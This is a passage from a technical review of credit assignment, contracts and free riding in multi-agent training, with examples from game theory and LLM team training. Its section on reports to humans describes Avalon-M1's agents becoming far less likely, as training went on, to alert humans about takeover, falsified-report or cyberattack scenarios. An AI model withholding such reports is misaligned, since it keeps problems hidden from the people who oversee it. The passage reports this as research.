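Agents with different owners compete for real money, as in the earlier example of four companies splitting a customer's fee. Paying bonuses from a pot of money changes which ones work best. *Luce contracts* (Goel and Hann-Caruthers, 2024) studies a principal with a fixed budget that has no other use, such as an allowance of computing time that expires at the end of the month. Each agent works on a separate task, and everyone can see which tasks succeed.

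Suppose there are two agents, the budget is 1, and a success probability of p costs an agent p². The table compares three ways to use the budget.

| Rule | Each agent's chance of success |
|---|---|
| Those who succeed share the whole budget equally | 40% |
| Each success earns 0.5 | 25% |
| Each agent earns 0.5, but only if both succeed | 0% |

The third rule, a team bonus like Holmström's, fails because it pays an agent only if its partner succeeds too, so each agent's doubts about the other reduce its own effort. With a large enough budget, the rule would have one equilibrium in which both agents always succeed and another in which neither tries. The second rule leaves half the budget unspent when only one agent succeeds. Goel and Hann-Caruthers prove that, whatever mixture of successes the principal prefers, the best rule always gives the whole budget to the agents who succeed.

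This result depends on the principal seeing each agent's successes. If four agents write one program together and the principal can see only whether the program works, no agent has a separate success to reward.

#### Credit with a fixed total

Trainers sometimes fix the total reward deliberately. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) trains a language model to find varied solutions by giving a larger share of the reward to correct answers that differ from the others. The total for each batch stays fixed, so the model can't inflate it by producing variety for its own sake. The answers all come from one model and update the same weights, so there is no separate agent to free ride. If a trainer divided a fixed total among separate agents, a split based on each agent's contribution might preserve its incentives, but an equal split would not if each agent alone bore the burden of its effort.

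Current systems for training teams of language models mostly avoid the problem. Zhang describes several that give every agent the whole team reward, including one that adds each agent's Shapley value to it. This addition can lead agents to put in too much effort when effort has a private cost. In the additive example, an agent's Shapley value is its own effort, so if the two rewards count equally, each extra unit of effort earns the agent 2. Each agent then makes an effort of 2, and together they produce 4, but their costs also total 4, so the surplus is zero.

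#### Advantages that cancel out

A training formula can impose a budget by accident when it compares teammates with one another. Suppose the trainer gives each agent the shared reward R minus its own cost cᵢ, and then subtracts the average across the team in that attempt. Agent i's advantage is

(R − cᵢ) − (R − c̄) = c̄ − cᵢ,

where c̄ is the team's average cost. The shared reward has disappeared. If one agent spends 0.5 on checking the work and its teammate spends nothing, their advantages are −0.25 and 0.25 whether the team succeeds or fails. Training therefore teaches both to do less. This is worse than dividing the reward, which at least leaves each agent a fraction of what it adds.

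The usual form of GRPO doesn't set teammates against each other, because it compares whole attempts instead of teammates. The advantages in a group add up to zero across attempts, so teammates can all gain from the same success. *Dr. MAS* (2026) changes the calculation because agents in different roles may have very different rewards, which makes a common average unstable. It compares each agent's rewards with that agent's own average, according to *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment. This also avoids setting teammates against each other.

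### Contracts that agents learn

Holmström's principal knows the right target and the right bonuses. Researchers have also trained agents to find suitable payments themselves.

In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2023) let one agent propose a contract before the game starts. The contract moves reward between agents depending on what they do, and it takes effect only if every agent accepts. Their simplest example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which both players do better if both cooperate but each gains by defecting. The contract transfers 1.5 of a defector's reward to the other player. The table shows one player's payoffs with and without the contract.

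| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | −1, unchanged | −3 becomes −1.5 |
| Player defects | 0 becomes −1.5 | −2, unchanged |

With the contract, cooperating is better whatever the partner does. Both players get −1 instead of −2, so both have a reason to sign.

These payments add up to zero, so the contract doesn't break the budget. It works because, unlike Holmström's sharing rules, it can depend on each agent's actions. In another of the games, for example, every unit an agent invests produces 1.2 units, which the group divides equally. In a group of four, an investor gets back only 0.3 units for each unit it invests, so a selfish agent invests nothing. A contract that charges an agent 0.8 for every unit it fails to invest makes investing worthwhile, because the agent loses 0.7 by investing and 0.8 by holding back. If all four invest, nobody pays the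 charge.

Christoffersen and colleagues prove that with a rich enough choice of contracts, every equilibrium is best for the group, as long as agents never make threats they wouldn't carry out. But the proposer can take all the gain. In the prisoner's dilemma, the proposer could demand 1 unit of reward from its partner for signing, leaving the partner with −2, the same as without a contract. The guarantee fails if more than one agent can propose contracts, because an agent may then play badly to improve its position in later bargaining.

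Agents find it hard to judge a contract before they know how everyone will behave under it. The training method, MOCA, therefore starts with randomly chosen contracts, so that the agents learn to play under many of them. It then freezes their play and trains them only to propose and accept contracts. The researchers tested it in five games with two, four and eight agents. In the prisoner's dilemma, it reached the best possible result for all three group sizes. In Cleanup, where agents can pay one another up to 0.2 for each piece of waste removed from the river, it did better than a single controller trained to run all the agents. It did worse than that controller in the larger investment games, where standard training with contracts worked better. The researchers designed the form of each contract by hand, so the agents had to learn only one number, such as the price per piece of waste.

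#### A principal that learns what to pay

Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues (2024), in *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gave an outsider control of the payments. They used the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue agent collect coins on a 7 × 7 grid for 50 steps. An agent gets 1 for each coin of its own colour and 0.2 for any other coin. A selfish agent takes every coin it can reach, including those worth five times as much to the other agent.

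At every step, the principal recommends an action to each agent and pays each one according to what both do. It can't impose fines. It learns to maximise the agents' total reward and, as a secondary aim, to pay as little as possible. It also tries to set payments that make following its recommendation each agent's best choice whatever the other does. Holmström's bonus lacks this last property, so both agents idling can still be an equilibrium under it.

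The principal achieved the best possible total reward with payments equal to just over 30% of it. When Ivanov and colleagues trained new agents from scratch under the finished payment policy, the total reward and the payments stayed almost the same, and the agents followed the recommendations in about 80% to 90% of situations. A simpler scheme spent the same amount but paid each agent a constant share of the total reward. It did much worse because it paid too much in some situations and too little in others.

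This principal's own reward rises with the agents' success, so it has no reason to want them to fail. A company that kept whatever its agents didn't earn would not necessarily want them to succeed. The principal in this experiment also sees both agents' actions, so it doesn't have to deal with hidden effort.

*Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) applies a similar idea to a language-model agent that solves mathematics problems. The principal tries 21 shares of the proceeds over 3,000 episodes and settles on one close to the theoretical best. Because there is only one agent, the principal never has to divide the proceeds among a team.

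#### Contracts between language models

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had six language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, write their own contracts. The models played four games in which selfish choices harm the group, and were told to maximise their own points. Each player proposed a set of payments that added up to zero, the players voted, and the winning contract took effect if everyone accepted it.

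The models achieved 7% of the possible gain from cooperation without contracts and 80% with them. They achieved 70% when they could delegate decisions to a mediator, 59% when they played repeatedly with the same partner, and at most 32% when they had information about a new partner's past behaviour. In a three-player game about contributing to a common fund, 94% of the proposed contracts made contributing the best choice whatever the others did. Everyone refusing to sign or cooperate was still an equilibrium, as everyone idling is under Holmström's bonus, but most of the models avoided it.

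Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, tested pairs of models in a board game where players pay coloured chips to cross squares and may need each other's chips to reach the goal. Promises to pay for a partner's later moves were not binding, and players broke 32% of them on average. Contracts that a program enforced automatically raised the pairs' combined score from 77% to 89% of the maximum.

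Contracts in ordinary language, which another model interpreted during play, were less reliable. On boards where each player needed the other's help, both reached the goal in 79% of games with program-enforced contracts, 61% with no contract and only 46% with ordinary-language contracts. The two kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, usually too few to reach the goal. But players with an ordinary-language contract proposed fewer than half as many further deals, often because they believed the contract already gave them what they needed.

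## How well agents trained on a shared reward alone perform

If agents trained on a shared reward alone, without contracts, monitors or difference rewards, usually became idle, their teams should do clearly worse than teams with individual credit, and perhaps no better than one agent working alone. Holmström's theorem doesn't predict idleness when every agent receives the whole reward, but noise, bad equilibria and flawed training formulas could still cause it.

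### StarCraft and games with rare rewards

Researchers designed value decomposition and COMA on the assumption that a team's reward was too weak a signal for its individual members. Later results in StarCraft cast doubt on this. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) cites two comparisons on the same StarCraft benchmarks, by Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2020) and Yu and colleagues (2022). In these comparisons, agents that shared their weights and trained with ordinary proximal policy optimisation (PPO) on the team reward alone matched the methods built for credit assignment. *Avalon-M1* also cites a 2019 study of hide-and-seek in which agents with shared weights and a team reward developed a division of labour.

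This fits the theory, since the agents had no private cost of effort. In battles like those used to test COMA, the team also earns rewards for damage and kills during the fight, so a useful action often brings a reward soon after the agent takes it. But these comparisons measure the team's success, and a team can win while one unit stays out of the fight.

Agents can learn nothing from a shared reward if their team hardly ever earns it. In *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, Mao and Perrault (2026) had language models with 2 to 4 billion parameters play three grid games. When one of these models chose every step and turn itself, its teams scored zero in all three games, before and after training. In the apple-and-river game Cleanup, the untrained agents fired their cleaning beam in 95.8% of decisions but never turned to face the dirt. Training raised this share to 98.4%.

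Nearly every attempt earned zero, so the training method, a version of GRPO, had no better attempts to reinforce. Dividing credit more precisely with difference rewards would hardly have helped until the teams could find rewards more easily, because changing one agent's action in a failed attempt usually leaves the reward at zero. Mao and Perrault solved the problem by letting the models choose from a menu of short tasks, such as cleaning the dirt at a given spot, which a program turned into individual moves.

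### Kimi K2.5's frozen sub-agents

Developers of language-model teams disagree about whether to train every agent on the team's result. Moonshot trained only the orchestrator of Kimi K2.5, the agent that assigns the work, and froze the weights of its sub-agents. According to Zarov and colleagues, the company cited ambiguous credit assignment and unstable training.

When the sub-agents are frozen, only the orchestrator learns, and their answers are part of its environment, like the results of a web search. Freezing prevents a sub-agent from learning to be idle, but also from learning to be a better teammate, and the orchestrator may still learn to give it no work.

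Moonshot's caution may be appropriate because its teams can be large. Zhang notes that Kimi K2.6 raised the reported maximum number of sub-agents from 100 to 300. In the earlier game, where agents choose useful or harmful actions at random, the correlation between one agent's action and the team's reward would be 0.33 in a team of nine and 0.06 in a team of 300.

### One advantage for a whole organisation

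General Reasoning, which developed Avalon-M1, trained up to nine agents together without estimating how much any of them had contributed.

1. A "CEO" agent reads the task, hires up to eight specialists and writes a description of each one's role.
2. The agents work at the same time. They share files, post on a message board and can read one another's complete records. All of them run on the same weights, so they differ only in their instructions and in what they have read and done.
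3. When the task ends or time runs out, the program adds up all the rewards the organisation has earned.
4. It compares this total with those of other attempts at the same task, in groups of 16, and gives the resulting advantage to every token that any of the agents wrote.

The deadline gives the agents a reason to divide the work. Suppose a task needs three searches that take 40 minutes each. Without a time limit, the team earns the same reward whether one agent does all three searches or three agents do one each. With a one-hour limit, an agent working alone can finish only one search, so the team loses reward if the others stay idle. Zarov and colleagues raised the limit from two hours to just over five during training. They preferred tasks that give partial credit, such as a program that passes some of its tests, so that an interrupted attempt still earned some reward.

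The deadline applied to the whole team. No agent was individually penalized for the tokens or time it used, so the reward gave no agent a private reason to slack off. The reward also included a penalty for hiring fewer specialists than the budget allowed, so the CEO's decision to hire them is no evidence that they were useful.

Training also used a lot of data to overcome the noise. Each update used at least 3,200 attempts, and about 14,400 towards the end. Zarov and colleagues doubt that this approach alone would work for hundreds of agents.

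#### Gains over a single agent

After 200 training steps, Avalon-M1 scored higher in a team with eight specialists than alone on 12 of 16 benchmarks, and its average across all 16 was 3.6 percentage points higher. Nemotron 3 Super, which NVIDIA trained from the same base model without this method, scored an average of 2.7 points lower as a team with the same tools than it did alone. Training on the collective reward may therefore have taught Avalon-M1 to use its teammates, although Nemotron may also have done worse as a team because it had never used these tools.

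Zarov and colleagues made two further comparisons to find out how much of the gain came from more computation. In one, a single agent had to keep working until it had written as many tokens as the team of eight specialists. In the other, eight agents worked on the task separately, and the same model then picked one of their answers. The table shows scores in per cent.

| Benchmark | One agent | Two specialists | Four specialists | Eight specialists | One agent, same number of tokens | Eight separate attempts |
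|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced mathematical proofs | 23.8 | 43.7 | 45.2 | 39.0 | 38.8 | 34.8 |
| JobBench (professional work) | 21.4 | 30.3 | 34.2 | 37.0 | 33.0 | 25.2 |
| DRACO (research reports) | 50.5 | 55.2 | 56.2 | 57.4 | 56.0 | 50.4 |
| BrowseComp (finding facts) | 19.3 | 29.3 | 28.7 | 28.0 | 20.7 | 35.8 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 48.3 | 46.1 | 47.2 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 49.4 |
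| SWE-Bench Pro (repairing software) | 27.5 | 35.3 | 29.4 | 23.5 | 29.4 | 25.5 |

On the benchmarks where the team beat the single agent, giving the single agent as many tokens as the team recovered about four fifths of the gain. The separate attempts also scored within a point of the team on average. The team had a clearer advantage in speed because its members worked in parallel. The single agent with the same number of tokens took about three times as long, and the separate attempts took almost twice as long.

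The team usually generated four to eight times as many tokens as a single agent. The reward didn't count the cost of these tokens, so for a developer who pays for them, the team surplus could have fallen even where the score rose.

#### Coding tasks

Teams did not help much with programming. On Terminal-Bench, eight specialists solved six fewer of the 89 tasks than one agent did. On SWE-Bench Pro, two specialists solved four more of the 51 tasks than one agent, but eight solved two fewer. On ProgramBench, one agent scored 30.6% and eight specialists scored 31.2%.

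Idle specialists are unlikely to be the main reason the team did badly. On Terminal-Bench, a lone agent did almost as badly when it had to use as many tokens as the team, so the extra work itself seems to have been of little use. Programmers also depend on one another's changes to the same files. Zarov and colleagues note that OpenAI advises in its documentation against using sub-agents for tasks with frequent changes to shared material, and that Anthropic's researchers have called most coding a poor fit for agent teams.

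#### Unequal work inside the organisation

Some of Avalon-M1's specialists did far more than others. In software projects, "lead" roles grew from about 1% of hires to 11% during training. A lead used tools for productive work twice as often as the other specialists and spent only 6.5% of its tool calls on coordination, compared with 31% for the rest. At first, 71% of the teams' opening plans divided the program into parts for different agents to write, but by the end only 36% did. Almost half of the plans by then had one agent write most of the code while others tested and reviewed it.

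Measured by lines of code alone, the agents' output resembles free riding. The number of lines grew roughly with the number of specialists to the power 0.41, so eight specialists together wrote about 2.3 times as much as one, or less than a third as much per specialist. But the total number of turns the agents took grew faster, to the power 0.80, so they were also doing other things, including coordination, which rose from 12% of working time with one specialist to 30% with eight.

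Many of these projects also needed only a fixed amount of code, such as a copy of an existing program. The exponent was 0.66 in projects with more room for different approaches and 0.31 in those with a fixed goal. When little code is left to write, it may be efficient for extra programmers to write little. The exponents are also probably somewhat too low, because the count of specialists leaves out the CEO, which does some of the work.

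The share of attempts in which a specialist planned or offered to help a teammate also rose, from 10% to almost 60%. A specialist's offer to help does not show that it contributed, and Zarov and colleagues did not measure how much each one added by removing the specialist and running the task again.

The scores don't settle the dispute with Moonshot, because Zarov and colleagues trained no version with individual credit or frozen sub-agents for comparison. They also lacked the computing power to train a single agent to the same extent on the same tasks. Their result shows that nine agents can learn useful teamwork from a shared reward alone, but not that this is the best way to train them.

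### Cooperation when payoffs are private

A model that has learned to work for a shared reward might also cooperate when its own payoff conflicts with the group's. Zarov and colleagues tested this by placing copies of Avalon-M1 from different stages of training in a series of games that they had not trained the model on.

The clearest test of free riding was a public goods game, in which players decide how much of their own allowance to put into a common fund. The average contribution was about half the allowance after 50 training steps and rose to 81% after 100. It then fell to 31% at step 150 and recovered to about half by step 200. The later versions contributed generously at first but cut their contributions as the game went on. In 71% of games from step 150 onwards, nobody contributed in the final round, compared with 23% at step 100. When players could punish one another, contributions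 stayed between 94% and 97% throughout training.

In the stag hunt, each of eight players can either hunt a stag, which succeeds only if at least six take part, or catch a hare for a guaranteed 4 tokens. Hunting the stag together is an equilibrium and earns the most tokens, but a player who doubts that enough others will join should choose the hare. The share of players that chose the stag fell from 98% to 56% during training. Their written reasoning mentioned the safety of the hare more often, but openly selfish language did not increase. One copy calculated that only four players had hunted the stag in the previous round and decided that joining them was too risky. This is the table-lifting robots' trap rather than free riding, because a player who abandons the hunt gains nothing if the others are ready to take part.

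Other games gave different results:

- Players who shared a fishery asked for about the sustainable amount at every stage of training, and the fish never ran out.
- Players in two rival teams spent 56% of their tokens on harming the other team at step 50, but only 10% to 12% by the last stages. They kept many of the tokens they saved and never put more than 1% into a fund that would have benefited both teams.
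- In a crew of eight with limited air, two members had to leave so that the others could survive. Enough members left in all 270 runs up to step 190. At step 200, the crew failed in 2 of 30 runs, because most of those chosen by lot refused to go and nobody took their place.

The last failure is close to free riding. Everyone benefits if somebody leaves, but whoever leaves bears the whole loss. The model never practiced such choices in training, because its agents had no private payoffs to give up.

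The collective reward may not have caused these changes. They occurred in a single training run, with no model trained alone on the same tasks for comparison, and several of them reversed. They still show that a model's success on a shared reward poorly predicts its behavior when payoffs are divided.

#### Fewer reports to people outside the team

In Zarov and colleagues' three scenarios, Avalon-M1's agents almost always refused to take harmful actions themselves, but they became less likely to tell a human about a problem.

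| Scenario | What the agents refused to do | Reports to humans at step 50 | Reports later in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking control from a human committee | No agent took control | All runs | At most 7% of runs from step 100 |
| A doctored safety report | At least 99% refused to sign | 68% of agents | 36–38% at the lowest point, 53% at step 200 |
| A joint cyberattack | No agent joined in | 77% of runs | 0–3% of runs from step 150 |

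For most of training, the agents kept considering in their reasoning whether to send a report, but did not send one. In the cyberattack scenario, at least one agent considered alerting the evaluators in 97% to 100% of runs up to step 180, but in 70% at step 200.

Zarov and colleagues suggest that the agents learned to focus on their own organisation because training never rewarded them for reporting to anyone outside it, though they did not test this explanation. If they are right, better credit assignment would not help, because even a perfectly calculated difference reward for a warning is zero if the team's reward does not depend on the warning.

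### Real cooperation and an idle partner

Mao and Perrault's experiments show more directly why a good team reward can hide an idle agent. Once the models could choose from the menu, the same training method raised their scores in all three games. Every agent received the same advantage, based on the team's total. Each agent also had its own adapter, a small set of trainable weights added to a shared frozen model. The results below are for Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. The cooking game Overcooked appears twice because Mao and Perrault used two kitchens.

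| Game | Average team result | What the agents did | Result of each agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanup, seven agents | 93 apples | Three ate apples, three cleaned and one hardly moved | Not tested |
| Overcooked, each cook can make soup alone | 6.8 soups | One cook did most of the work, the other waited in 72% of its choices | 4 and 2 soups |
| Overcooked, cooks need each other | 7.6 soups | They passed ingredients across the counter | 0 and 0 soups |
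| Commons Harvest, seven agents | 98 apples | About two picked apples while the others waited | Not tested |

In Cleanup, three agents cleaned, which earned no direct reward, and ate no apples. If each agent had been rewarded only for its own apples, they would have given up reward by cleaning. The shared reward also rewarded them for apples that others ate, and they learned to clean without any instructions about roles. Mao and Perrault checked the roles in only one training run. The amounts are also uncertain, because they report 57 to 60 apples for each of the three eaters, and the sum is far more than the team's average of 93.

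In the first Overcooked kitchen, the pair scored well although one cook mostly waited. Mao and Perrault describe this as a team with one worker and one idler, but the solo results in the last column of the table suggest that the waiting cook still contributed. If the busy cook was the one that delivered four soups alone, its partner added about 2.8 to the pair's total of 6.8, though the solo results may not reflect what each cook does when paired. The 72% is also a share of choices rather than time, and a wait may be shorter than a trip across the kitchen.

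In the second kitchen, one side had the ingredients and the other had the pots and the serving window, so the cooks could deliver soup only if both worked. The same training method produced regular handovers there. But a developer could not have told from the two kitchens' rewards, 6.8 and 7.6 soups, which pair was cooperating.

Waiting was useful in Commons Harvest, where apples grow back only while at least one is left on a patch. The untrained agents stripped all six patches by about step 200 of a 400-step game. After training, about two and a half patches survived to the end because most agents held back. A developer who replaced the waiting agents with busier ones might have destroyed those patches too. The total harvest rose only from 77 to 98 apples, so the reward reflected little of the change in the agents' behaviour.

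### When joint training beats training one model

In *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked whether agents that train together learn anything that one model could not learn alone. They trained three kinds of team on mathematics and programming, using three sizes of the Qwen3 model. Every agent received 1 if the team's final answer was correct and 0 otherwise, with no penalties for individual agents. They also trained a single model by itself and then used copies of it to fill every role in a team.

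The table shows the percentage of mathematics problems that the 4-billion-parameter teams solved, each at its best point in training.

| Team | Untrained | Trained together, separate adapters | Trained together, one shared adapter | Copies of a model trained alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A generator and an evaluator | 48.2 | 75.2 | 65.8 | 71.9 |
| Three voters and an aggregator | 53.0 | 68.1 | 59.4 | 71.0 |
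| An orchestrator, three workers and a synthesiser | 54.8 | 67.9 | 69.6 | 76.1 |

Training on the shared reward improved every team. But for two of the three kinds of team, training one model alone and copying it worked as well or better. Only the generator and evaluator with separate adapters outperformed such copies, at all three model sizes in mathematics and at the two smaller sizes in programming. Each team was trained only once, so small differences mean little.

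The successful pair learned to use several turns. The generator could write at most 5,120 tokens at a time, and the evaluator learned to send back answers that had been cut off. The generator learned to finish its first answer mainly when it was likely to be right, and to complete the others later. In the 4-billion-parameter team, the share of correct first answers fell from 47% to 40%, while the share of correct final answers rose to 75%. Someone who graded only the first answers might have concluded that the generator had started to slack.

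As with Avalon-M1, much of the team's gain came from more computation. For the two larger models, a fixed rule that sent back every unfinished answer did about as well as the evaluator. The single model also improved when it had more room to write. With up to 15,360 tokens at once, the 4-billion-parameter version solved 76.3% of the problems without a partner.

#### Is the shared reward to blame?

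An agent trained on a shared reward is often rewarded for a mistake. When the 4-billion-parameter voters with separate adapters were near their best, about a quarter of their wrong answers still earned the full reward because the team's final answer was correct. Rewarding wrong answers might make the voters careless, and they did solve fewer problems than a model trained alone.

Zeng and colleagues tested this with the 1.7-billion-parameter model by rewarding each voter for its own answer instead. The voters still ended up less accurate than the model trained alone. The shared reward widened the gap late in training but did not create it.

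The voters' performance also declined after its peak. With separate adapters, this team's accuracy fell from 50.9% at step 190 to 40.7% at step 300, and more of the voters' answers hit the length limit. The decline also occurred when each voter was rewarded for its own answer, and even when the model trained without a team, so growing slack doesn't seem to explain it. The three voters used one adapter, and the program updated it three times in each training step, once for each voter's answers. When Zeng and colleagues combined these into a single update, the team learned as quickly and showed no decline, even over a longer run.

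### What shared weights change

If every agent uses the same weights, it is less clear who is free riding. In Avalon-M1, for example, the CEO and its specialists are the same model with different instructions. A habit of skipping checks is not specific to one specialist, since the same weights may act as the CEO in the next attempt. Training can still produce a model that works less in some roles or situations than in others.

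Shared weights do not by themselves remove the incentive to free ride. In the additive example from Holmström's theorem, suppose two copies of a model split the output equally, and one shared weight sets the effort, a, that each copy makes. If the program credits each copy's action only with that copy's payoff, slightly more effort raises the payoff at a rate of 1/2 through the copy's share of the output and lowers it at a rate of a through the effort itself. Both copies' updates therefore push the shared weight towards 1/2, as if the copies were separate agents.

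If the program instead credits each action with the sum of both payoffs, a small increase in effort adds to that sum at a rate of 1 and subtracts from it at a rate of a, so the weight rises to 1, the first-best effort. Avalon-M1's method gives every agent's tokens the same credit for the total reward, so training doesn't push its shared weights toward free riding in this way.

Sharing weights does not solve the table-lifting robots' problem either. If both lift with the same probability p, lifting more often raises the expected reward only when p is above 25%, the same threshold as for two robots with separate weights. Below that threshold, training still leads both to stand still.

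Shared weights can also make it harder to divide the work. When Mao and Perrault had all their agents share one adapter, the Cleanup team's average fell from 93 apples to 0.1, because the agents tended to clean together or eat together. In the first Overcooked kitchen, the average fell from 6.8 soups to 2.3. In Commons Harvest, where the agents don't need separate roles, it fell only from 96 apples to 90. These comparisons used one training run each. Avalon-M1 combined shared weights with different roles, perhaps because it is a much larger model and its CEO writes each specialist a job description.

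All the roles share one adapter, and the training formula determines how much each role influences it. Zeng and colleagues' program averaged the update over the tokens in each answer, so a 3,000-token answer from a voter would count as much as a 100-token answer from the aggregator, and each of the aggregator's tokens would have 30 times the weight of a voter's. In the mathematics teams they examined, this weighting let the role that decided the final answer dominate the updates, and the agents that solved the problems learned slowly.

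When Zeng and colleagues gave longer answers more weight in training the 1.7-billion-parameter voting team, the team took 136 training steps to reach 90% of the gain that both it and the unadjusted team achieved. The unadjusted team took 281. Its voters had improved slowly because of how the program averaged their updates, although they received the same reward as the aggregator and saved nothing by doing poor work.
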